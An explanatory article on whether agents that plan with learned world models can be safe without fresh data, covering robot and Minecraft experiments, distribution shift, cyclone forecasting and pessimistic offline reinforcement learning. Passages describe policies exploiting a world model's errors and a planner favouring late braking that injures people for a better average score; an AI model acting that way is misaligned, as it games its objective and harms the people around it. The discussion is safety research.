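# Can an agent that acts from an internal world model be safe without new data?

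## What a world model is, and what new data does for an agent

A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the current situation and a possible action. In AI research, an agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, or a program that plays a video game. An agent with a world model can try an action in the model before trying it in the world, which is useful where real mistakes would be serious. But errors in the model can become errors in what the agent does. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent can be safe once it gets less new experience, or none, partly because they count different things as new experience.

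The idea of a world model is older than deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to theories of mental models in cognitive science and to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that its own networks generated. The term has since spread to video generators and other systems that predict the future without taking actions as input. These are of limited use for control, because a planner has to compare the outcomes of different actions, such as braking and not braking, and these systems can't predict the outcome of each one.

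### One cycle, step by step

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes an agent with a world model in standard notation. At time $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$ of observations and actions, and a task $g$. Its policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability based on the history and the task, and the agent draws one action from these probabilities, written $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$. An encoder $\phi$ compresses the history into a list of numbers, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. The world model, $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, takes this list and an action and predicts the action's consequence as the next list. Its parameters $\theta$ are the numerical weights that training adjusts.

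Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a family of robot world models from Meta that shows the parts at work. One cycle on a real robot arm goes like this:

1. Encode. Two cameras photograph the scene, and the encoder turns the images into features, a grid of numbers. The encoder has already done the same with a photograph of the finished task, the goal image.
2. Predict. For a candidate sequence of actions, the world model predicts the features that would follow the first action, then takes its own prediction as the input for the second, and so on. A chain of this kind is a rollout.
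3. Score. The planner measures how far the last predicted features lie from the goal features, and a smaller distance is better. It samples many action sequences, keeps those that score well, samples new ones around them and repeats.
4. Act. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes new pictures and plans again. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an earlier system in the same line, the robot executed only the first action before replanning.

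The training data was 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, of which 6,692 hours included recordings of the robots' actions. Without task-specific tuning, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one, and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere.

RoboJEPA uses its world model while the robot is working. The other main use, imagination training, comes earlier. The agent's policy trains on rollouts of the world model instead of on real experience, and a learned reward predictor scores the results. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained their Minecraft agent Dreamer 4 this way from a fixed set of recordings. Once training ends, the policy can pick actions directly, without search and perhaps without a world model on board, which makes it fast. However, Wang, Zhang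 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the policy can retain the biases of the rollouts it learned from. If an engineer later finds and fixes the mistake in the world model, the policy still needs to be retrained.

A second, independent distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop action. An agent acts in open loop when it follows a plan fixed in advance, and in closed loop when it revises each action based on what it observes. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared the two on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks. With five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 23% of episodes when it saw only the first camera image and then worked from its own predicted states, and in 30% when it replanned from a new observation after every step. With thirty-step rollouts, the figures were 36% and 52%.

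Observing again helps, but less than one might expect, because many of the failures came from a planner that did not look far enough ahead. Neither a better model nor more observation fixes that. Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five and the rollout stayed at five steps.

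### Four things that "external input" can mean

The robot in the RoboJEPA experiments keeps receiving camera images, but its weights never change. Whether it runs without new data depends on which of four inputs "new data" means.

Run-time observation is what the agent senses while acting, whether or not it learns from it. Its value depends on what the model takes as input. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) finds that predictors that plan in open loop from a single image cannot detect a change in physics, because the change never enters their input. It contrasts them with rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots in which the controller estimates friction, payload and terrain from roughly half a second of the robot's recent movement and corrects for them as the robot walks.

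New training data is fresh experience that changes the world model or the policy. It can teach an agent things it could not learn through observation with fixed weights, and what it learns lasts beyond the current trip. But Wang and colleagues note that an update that improves performance in recent conditions may degrade an ability the agent already had.

People can correct a robot quickly by intervening while it acts, or more slowly by changing its software. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes both. People who monitor Serve Robotics' sidewalk robots can step in when something goes wrong, and after robots crashed into bus shelters, the company changed the software so that they slow down near shelters. A correction may later serve as training data, but it can teach a world model something false if the log records the wrong action. Suppose the robot's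 policy proposes to drive on, a remote operator brakes instead, and the robot stops. If the log pairs the proposed action with the outcome, a world model trained on it will learn that driving on makes the robot stop. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the action the policy proposed from the action the robot executed.

Outside tests are measurements that people make on the agent, usually before they deploy it. In the University of Lincoln's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), testers place an obstacle at various points along a robot's path, trigger a detection, and record the reaction time, the braking time and the remaining distance, with at least five repeats of each trial. The results may affect whether someone deploys the robot, but they don't change the robot itself.

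An agent can lose any one of these and keep the rest. A robot whose model is frozen but that still watches the floor lacks only new training data. A robot that follows a fixed plan with its cameras off lacks run-time observation, even if engineers retrain it every night on its logs. Feedback here means any signal from outside the model that depends on what really happened and can change what the agent does next. Observation, training data and human correction can all provide feedback, but a test result does so only if somebody acts on it. Two people can disagree about whether "an agent needs feedback" because one means retraining and the other means run-time observation.

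### Three ways for the model to be wrong

Take an imaginary delivery robot that has learned to brake on dry floors. If the grip of its wheels is what limits it, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction between wheel and floor, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 0.6$ on dry concrete, a robot moving at 2 metres per second stops in about 34 centimetres, and at half that speed in about 8.5. The square is why, in the words of one commissioning guide for mobile robots, *test braking distance*, "2× higher speed means 4× longer braking distance".

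The robot's world model may have too little data. Its logs might hold thousands of stops with an empty cargo box but only three with a full one, although a heavy payload lengthens braking. Such logs are large, but their coverage (how well they include the situations and actions that matter for a given use) is poor. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that a dataset can show a scene many times and still contain few outcomes of a particular action in it. The remedy is to record more stops with a full box.

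A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes the real world correctly. Suppose the engineers built the model so that stopping distance always rises in a straight line with speed. If they fit the line to stops at 1 metre per second, it predicts a stopping distance of 17 centimetres at 2 metres per second, which is half the true distance. Adding fast stops to the data will tilt the line until its predictions are too long at low speed and still too short at high speed. After that, more stops in the same mix of speeds will not move it. Many systems make this kind of assumption and show no sign of trouble. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) lists among its limits that its learning of physical parameters "assumes the correct equation family".

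Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or dynamics in the training data and those the agent meets when it is used. It takes several forms, and the robot can encounter all of them.

The robot may meet an unfamiliar situation, such as a glass bus shelter that its depth sensor registers as a few scattered points instead of a wall. The floor is dry and the brakes work as before, so the physics of stopping has not changed, but the model has no data on inputs like this.

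The dynamics may also change while the scene stays the same. If somebody has mopped the floor, $\mu$ drops to 0.2 and the stopping distance at full speed triples to just over a metre. If the water is hard to see, the change won't be apparent in the camera image. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) compares visible and hidden changes in dynamics using a real arm that pushes a box. In one condition, a cloth visible to the camera changes the friction under half the track. In the other, a hidden weight shifts the box's centre of mass without changing the image.

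The robot can still detect the change from its observations once it moves. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a simulated car that enters a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The gap between predicted and observed images rises sharply, but only once the car is in the zone. The delivery robot's safety therefore depends on whether it first slips at walking pace in an empty corridor or at full speed behind a pedestrian.

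Wet-floor data would help the robot next time only if its model has an input that distinguishes wet floors from dry ones. A model that predicts a single stopping distance for each speed, trained equally on both floors, would settle near 68 centimetres at full speed, which is twice the dry distance and a third of a metre short of the wet one. The problem began as a shift but is now misspecification, so more data of the same kind will not change the prediction.

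The remaining form of shift comes from the agent's own new behaviour. People drove the robot gently while it gathered its logs. If its planner then finds that braking late and hard saves time, the robot will often be in situations that its logs barely cover, although neither the floor nor the street has changed. Its behaviour can also change the street, for instance if pedestrians learn that the robot always stops and start stepping out in front of it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls shift caused by an algorithm's behaviour "auto-induced", as opposed to shift that would have happened anyway, such as snow on the roads after a summer of training data.

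Not all researchers call this last form a "shift". Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the agent's experience, such as the physics or the sensors. When a learned policy moves away from its data, they call it a gap in coverage. The late-braking robot is in the same danger under either name, but the name affects what people think they have tested. A robot's success on mopped floors doesn't show how it will cope with its own new habits, and Wibowo and colleagues argue that any claim of robustness should specify the changes it is based on.

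### What "safe" means

Safety here means a low probability of serious or irreversible harm. An agent can sometimes raise its average score by making such harm more likely. Suppose late braking saves the delivery robot 20 seconds a trip but injures someone once in 10,000 trips. If the scoring rule counts an injury as 100,000 lost seconds, injuries subtract 10 seconds a trip on average, leaving late braking with a net gain of 10 seconds. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would then injure someone about every ten days and still score better than if it braked earlier. Wang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between a budget on expected cost, which restricts only an average over many runs, and a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a given event.

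A heavier penalty would reverse the ranking, provided the model had the injury rate right. But a log of 10,000 late-braking trips has better than one chance in three of containing no injury at all. The events that decide whether the robot is safe are the ones its data are least likely to include, and the four main positions on the question differ over what to do about that:

- Past data can be enough, provided that the recorded experience covers the situations and actions that matter for the job.
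- Caution or proof can stand in for new data, because an agent can avoid plans whose outcomes it has little evidence about, or act only within limits that a mathematical guarantee covers.
- Feedback cannot be removed, since some errors come to light only when the agent acts and a signal from outside the model registers what really happened.
- A frozen, tested model is safest, because every update can undo behaviour that people have already checked.

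## The case that past data can be enough

The strongest argument for learning from a fixed record is that the alternative can hurt people. Suppose late braking by the delivery robot injures someone once in 10,000 trips, and the operator wants to measure that rate by trial and error. To estimate it to within about 30%, the fleet would have to make about 100,000 late-braking trips and injure about ten people. The robot can practise the same manoeuvre in a world model without harming anyone. Even harmless trial and error can be awkward. Zhu points out that real environments, unlike many benchmarks for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), may not offer cheap attempts that engineers can reset.

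Past data can be enough if it has good coverage, and how much it must cover depends on how far the model can generalize beyond it.

### Practising inside recorded Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, on a long task in the video game Minecraft. The player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, do the same again with iron, and finally dig up a diamond. Experienced people take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent's only experience of the game was 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players, with their actions and a log of game events. Training had three phases:

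1. Predict. A tokenizer learns to compress each video frame into a compact set of numbers, and to rebuild the frame from them even with up to 90% of the image missing. A dynamics model then learns to predict the next frame's numbers from earlier frames and the player's actions. In training it restores recorded frames that the researchers have mixed with random noise. In use it starts from pure noise and turns it into the next frame in four steps.
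2. Imitate and score. The researchers add new outputs to the dynamics model for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. One output learns to predict what the human players did next, and another learns to predict the reward, which comes from the logged game events.
3. Practise. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next frame, the reward output scores it, and the cycle repeats. A value estimate stands in for the rewards that would come after the rollout ends. Only the policy and the value estimate change in this phase.

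During practice, training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right].$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of $|D^+|$ imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the value estimate predicted, $D^-$ is the set of the others, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The first two terms make the actions in $D^+$ more likely and those in $D^-$ less likely, with equal weight on each set ($\alpha = 0.5$). The third term, with $\beta = 0.3$, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, the policy that imitates the human players. This keeps practice close to behaviour that the recordings cover, so it is similar to pessimism but milder. Pessimism scores a plan lower when there is little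 data about its outcome.

Hafner and colleagues trained the imitation output only on clips in which a player completed one of the tasks. They trained the dynamics model on clips drawn evenly from the whole record, because a model that learned mainly from successes would have predicted success too often.

They then ran each agent for 1,000 one-hour episodes in randomly generated worlds, where it started with no items. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

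| Item | VPT | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of web video, about a hundred times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. Gemma 3 is a general vision-language model, which Hafner and colleagues tuned to imitate the same recordings Dreamer 4 learned from. The third column is Dreamer 4 before it practised in imagination, so the gap between the last two columns is the effect of that practice. It made no difference for logs, added 12 percentage points for iron pickaxes, and produced the only seven episodes with a diamond. Earlier agents had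 also found diamonds, but only with fresh experience. One version of VPT played online for 194,000 hours, while Dreamer 3 needed only 1,400 hours of online play, with a simplified set of crafting actions.

A success rate of seven in 1,000 shows that an agent can learn a long skill from a fixed record. It doesn't show that the agent is reliable, and a failed episode in Minecraft harms no one. People playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the new model's memory lasted 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. Such gaps would matter on a pavement, where a delivery robot with the same memory might lose track of a pedestrian who had stepped behind a van ten seconds earlier.

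A side experiment may matter more for safety than the diamond result. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on video of the Nether and the End, two strange-looking regions of the game, without the actions that players took there. The model learned from the ordinary regions what each action does, and its predictions in the Nether and the End recovered 76% to 80% of the improvement that the missing action labels would have provided, depending on the measure of image similarity. If this carries over to real video, footage of accidents that nobody would stage could help fill the gaps in a robot's own logs. That footage would still have to exist, since a model trained without video of the Nether predicted it poorly.

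### Planning on a real robot

*V-JEPA 2* applied the same idea to robot arms. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts. They ran the resulting model on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, without collecting any new data there.

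The robot reached a target position in every trial. Averaged over the two laboratories, it moved a cup to its destination in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and was pretrained on over a million robot trajectories, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But *V-JEPA 2* reports that the robot grasped the box in only 25% of attempts when grasping was the whole task. For moving the cup and box, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages. The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the data.

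These samples are small, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. Even with twenty successes in twenty attempts at reaching, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. RoboJEPA had over a hundred times as many hours of video with recorded actions, yet without task-specific tuning it failed most pick-and-place attempts in a different set of trials.

Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 both worked without new training data, but they still received observations at run time. Dreamer 4 receives a real image from the game 20 times a second, or 72,000 in a one-hour episode, and V-JEPA 2 replans after each movement. Neither result is evidence that an agent can act well in open loop, without such observations. The V-JEPA 2 team also relied on feedback to position the camera. The model has to infer directions from the camera image and makes errors when the robot's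 base is out of view, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

### What competence implies about the model

Theory also gives this position some support. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at enough multi-step goals must have an accurate model of its environment encoded in its policy, even if nobody built one in. If an agent trained on past data proves competent, its competence is therefore evidence about how accurate its model is.

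The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent observes the state fully, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. A goal of depth $n$ is a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such chains. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

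$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that exclude each other. Suppose the delivery robot has to make 100 hard stops and can aim either to skid at most $k$ times or to skid more than $k$ times. A competent agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve, and its action reveals which one. Raising $k$ until the choice flips gives an estimate of the probability of a skid. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents far less competent than the theorem requires.

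The bound is useful for common events. With $n = 101$, $\delta = 0.1$ and an event that happens half the time, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. But for an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the bound is 0.0015, or 15 times that probability. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem while its policy encoded late braking as perfectly harmless. To bring the bound below the event's probability, the agent would have to be competent at chains of about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that there can be low-probability transitions an agent "is not required to learn".

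The guarantee also covers only the environment and goals for which someone has established the agent's competence. It assumes that the transition probabilities never change, and mopping the floor changes them. The failure rate $\delta$ is an input to the theorem, so people still have to measure it by testing, and the proof doesn't show that training on a given record will produce an agent with a low failure rate. Tests of short-term goals don't help either, because Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

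### Forecasting storms stronger than any on record

Weather forecasting is an unusually clean way to test how much a model can learn from past data, because researchers can delete part of the record and see which forecasts get worse. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which is roughly equivalent to removing all cyclones of Category 3 and above. That was a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control model on a record that was missing a random quarter but still included strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

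The full and control models forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong cyclones forecast them poorly. The pressure in its storms barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm lies below 970. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee as a moderate Category 3. An average score over the globe would not have exposed this failure, because the model was as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. Sun and colleagues stress that nothing in the forecasts themselves indicated that they were wrong.

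A second version of the experiment gives more support to the case for past data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model still forecast intensification for every Category 5 storm they tested there, and the pressure in many of its forecast storms fell well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, it did about as well as the model trained on the full record. Strong storms outside the tropics could not replace the missing cyclones, although their pressure falls just as low, because different physics drives them. So a record needs examples of the same mechanism at the same strength, but they need not come from every place where an agent will work. For the delivery robot, hard stops on wet floors in another city may be more useful than thousands of gentle stops on its own street.

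Newer models have improved greatly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 41 storms from 2025. The best AI model, FGN, predicted location better than the ensemble for about 90% of the storms, but it still underestimated peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that FGN is still influenced by its early training data, which understates the winds of strong cyclones. Training on better records of past cyclones seems to fix much of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted it.

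WeatherNext Cyclones is probably the best current example of past data being enough for a job with lives at stake, although the model, like the robots, starts each forecast from fresh observations. Its training data contains strong cyclones, so its success doesn't contradict the deletion experiment. Events more extreme than any in the training data remain hard to predict. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that AI models predict too few heat, cold and wind records and underestimate how extreme they are, and that the error grows with the margin by which the old record was broken. Collecting more data can't always close that gap, because some physically possible events are so rare that the historical record does not contain them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls these events gray swans.

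### Good predictions from a wrong map

A model can also be wrong about things that its past data covers densely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. When the network trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of points, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the network scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of this. A map reconstructed from another network's routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain that map, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced one much closer to the real Manhattan.

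The problem appeared when the researchers forced detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% it fell to 8%. A network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes every time at 10%, and 74% of the time when the researchers replaced three turns in four. It also had more data, but quantity alone is a poor explanation, because a third network trained on ten times as many near-shortest routes as the first coped no better with detours. The random routes helped because they included odd choices and their consequences. Logs from careful professional drivers lack such choices, and a delivery company is likely to have mostly logs of that kind.

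The Manhattan result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The shortest-route network was competent only at a narrow set of goals under undisturbed conditions, and that level of competence does not require an accurate map.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on physics. They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend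 on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

How much a wrong world model matters depends on the task. An agent that only needs to predict where a planet will be next week can do so just as well with the wrong law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested what happens when a model is used to answer a different kind of question. Agents that plan constantly use their models to answer new questions, because they look for actions that nobody took in the past data. Training a policy on experience simulated by the model adds the risk that the policy learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

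### What robot benchmarks measure

Existing tests of robots rarely show whether good predictions lead to good actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks. In 113 of them, a robot or simulated agent runs in closed loop and is scored on how well it does the task. Another 43 score only the quality of predictions or generated video. Only four (WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena) turn a prediction into executed actions and score the result.

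The 113 closed-loop benchmarks are still useful evidence because most of them accept any kind of agent, including one that plans with a world model. But an agent's success on them doesn't show whether its world model was responsible, and only 11 of the 160 benchmarks directly compare such agents with policies that map images straight to actions. Every planner relies on counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but Jena and colleagues also find that almost no benchmark measures it.

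## The case that caution or proof can stand in for new data

Even a large dataset leaves gaps in a world model, and planning exposes them. Supporters of this position accept that the gaps will remain and try to stop them from causing harm. Some make the agent avoid plans whose outcomes are uncertain given the data. Others restrict it to behaviour they can prove safe.

### Preferring the well-recorded action

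Suppose the delivery robot can cross a railway station by two routes. It arrived on time in 600 of 1,000 trips through the main concourse and in 3 of 4 trips through a side hall. The averages are 0.60 and 0.75, so a robot that picks the route with the higher average takes the side hall, based on only four trips. But a route that is on time only 40% of the time would have at least 3 on-time trips out of 4 in about 18% of cases.

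Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting a penalty, which in a simple version is one over the square root of the number of trips. The concourse then scores 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57 and the side hall 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so the cautious robot takes the concourse.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analysed this kind of rule for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and can't try anything out. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with a guarantee. For $A$ possible actions, of which action $a$ appears $N_a$ times in the record, the penalty is

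$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 3.2 divided by the square root of the count, so a provable guarantee needs a penalty three times as harsh as the simple one.

The reason it works is short. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of an action and $R^-(a)$ its pessimistic score, and suppose no score is above the true average. The agent picks the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest score, while the best action is really $a^*$. Then $R(\hat{a}) \ge R^-(\hat{a}) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

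$$R(a^*) - R(\hat{a}) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that a cautious agent's loss depends only on how far it underrates the best action, so thin data about the other actions does no harm. By contrast, a lucky streak on any one action can mislead an agent that follows raw averages. If the best action is missing from the record, the same argument holds for the best action the record does cover.

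The amount of data needed therefore depends on how often the record contains good behaviour. Chen and colleagues measure this with a coefficient $C^*$, which for a single choice is one divided by the best action's share of the data. Suppose the robot has two actions and we want 95% confidence that its loss is at most 0.1. If the best action makes up a tenth of the record, their bound requires about 81,000 recorded trips. If it makes up a hundredth, the number is ten times as large. If nobody ever took the best action, no amount of data is enough to match it.

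Chen and colleagues extend the result to long sequences of actions in an environment with finitely many states. Acting well there can require much less data than estimating the whole table of transition probabilities. An agent's world model can be wrong in most places, as long as it is right about one good way of doing the job and the agent keeps to it. Caution replaces data in this sense, because a robot that already has a good record of braking early does not have to find out what happens when it brakes late.

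### Penalties and halt states

In 2020 two research groups independently applied pessimism to learned world models. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, left the model alone and changed the reward. In a situation $s$, an action $a$ earns

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ is an upper limit on the model's prediction error for that situation and action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy then trains on rollouts of the model with the reduced rewards.

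If $u$ really is an upper limit, the policy's total reward in the penalised model can't exceed its total reward in the real world. The proof has three steps:

1. The gap between the total reward in the model and in the world is a sum along the rollout. Each term is the amount by which one wrongly predicted next state changes the reward the agent can expect from then on.
2. Nobody knows that future reward exactly, but it has a maximum. If each step pays at most $r_{\max}$ and a reward loses value by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, the maximum is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Each term is therefore at most $\gamma$ times this maximum times the model's error.
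3. Putting $u$ in place of the unknown error, and setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, gives a penalty at least as large as every term.

The proof requires a severe penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1 per step, $\lambda$ is 99. If a model puts 1% of its probability in the wrong place, the penalty cancels almost the whole reward for that step. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. They set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicted, and they acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

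The penalty still helped when the task took the agent away from its data. In one test, the data came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task. A policy trained in the world model without a penalty scored 14, while MOPO, which uses one, scored 2,531. But on data that mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The same method without a penalty scored 56, and plain imitation scored 112.

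*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts every pair of situation and action into "known", where it can guarantee that the model's error is at most $\alpha$, and "unknown". Inside the model, any unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward at every step and can never leave. A policy trained in this altered model learns to avoid unknown pairs. In practice, the method trains four models and labels a pair unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

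Kidambi and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots. Training in the unaltered model worked at first, but after a few hundred rounds of improvement the real performance of several robots fell sharply, probably because the policies had started to exploit the model's errors. With HALT, performance rose steadily, and the score in the altered model never exceeded the real score by much. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. A more recent method, in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region, which is mathematically the same as planning with a halt state.

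HALT exists only in the model. A real delivery robot in an unknown situation still has to do something, and whether it can stop safely depends on where it is. Stopping is usually harmless in a corridor but not on a level crossing.

### What the guarantees require

Both guarantees require a valid limit on the model's error, and the mathematics does not ensure that training a network will produce one. Even with a valid limit, small errors add up over a long task. In MOReL's bound, the altered model can overestimate a policy's total reward by up to $2\gamma\alpha r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, not counting any error about where the agent starts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and an error $\alpha$ of at most 1% throughout the known region, the bound is 198. Total reward can only range from −100 to 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. It becomes useful when the error is about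 one in 10,000, which lowers the bound to about 2.

The data also have to cover at least one good policy, and a better algorithm can't remove this requirement. Kidambi and colleagues prove that there are environments in which no offline method can match the best policy if that policy visits situations missing from the record. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every method in these environments falls short by about 1% of the maximum total reward even if the best policy spends only 0.2% of its time in such situations. Poor data had a much larger effect in their experiments. MOReL scored 3,663 on a simulated four-legged robot when it learned from a partly trained policy's record, and 1,001 when it learned from an equally large record of random movements.

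Pessimism protects against gaps in coverage, but it does little about the other ways a model can be wrong. A mopped floor that looks dry to the camera resembles the dry floors in thousands of recorded stops, so the penalty is close to zero just when the prediction is worst. A misspecified model causes a similar problem. If a straight line is the wrong shape for stopping distances, recording more stops shrinks the estimated uncertainty without correcting the error. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, lists offline learning with a misspecified model as an open problem, because existing guarantees assume that the learner can represent the true answer. For poor coverage, Steier advises holding back the new policy until people can collect more data, so this form of caution identifies where new data are needed but doesn't replace them.

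MOPO and MOReL provide a lower bound on average reward, which does not limit the probability of harm. Late braking can improve the delivery robot's average score despite the injuries, so a valid pessimistic score may still favour it once the record contains enough examples of it. The penalty covers uncertainty about outcomes, so it disappears once no uncertainty remains that an action will occasionally injure someone.

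### What caution costs, and methods that drop the penalty

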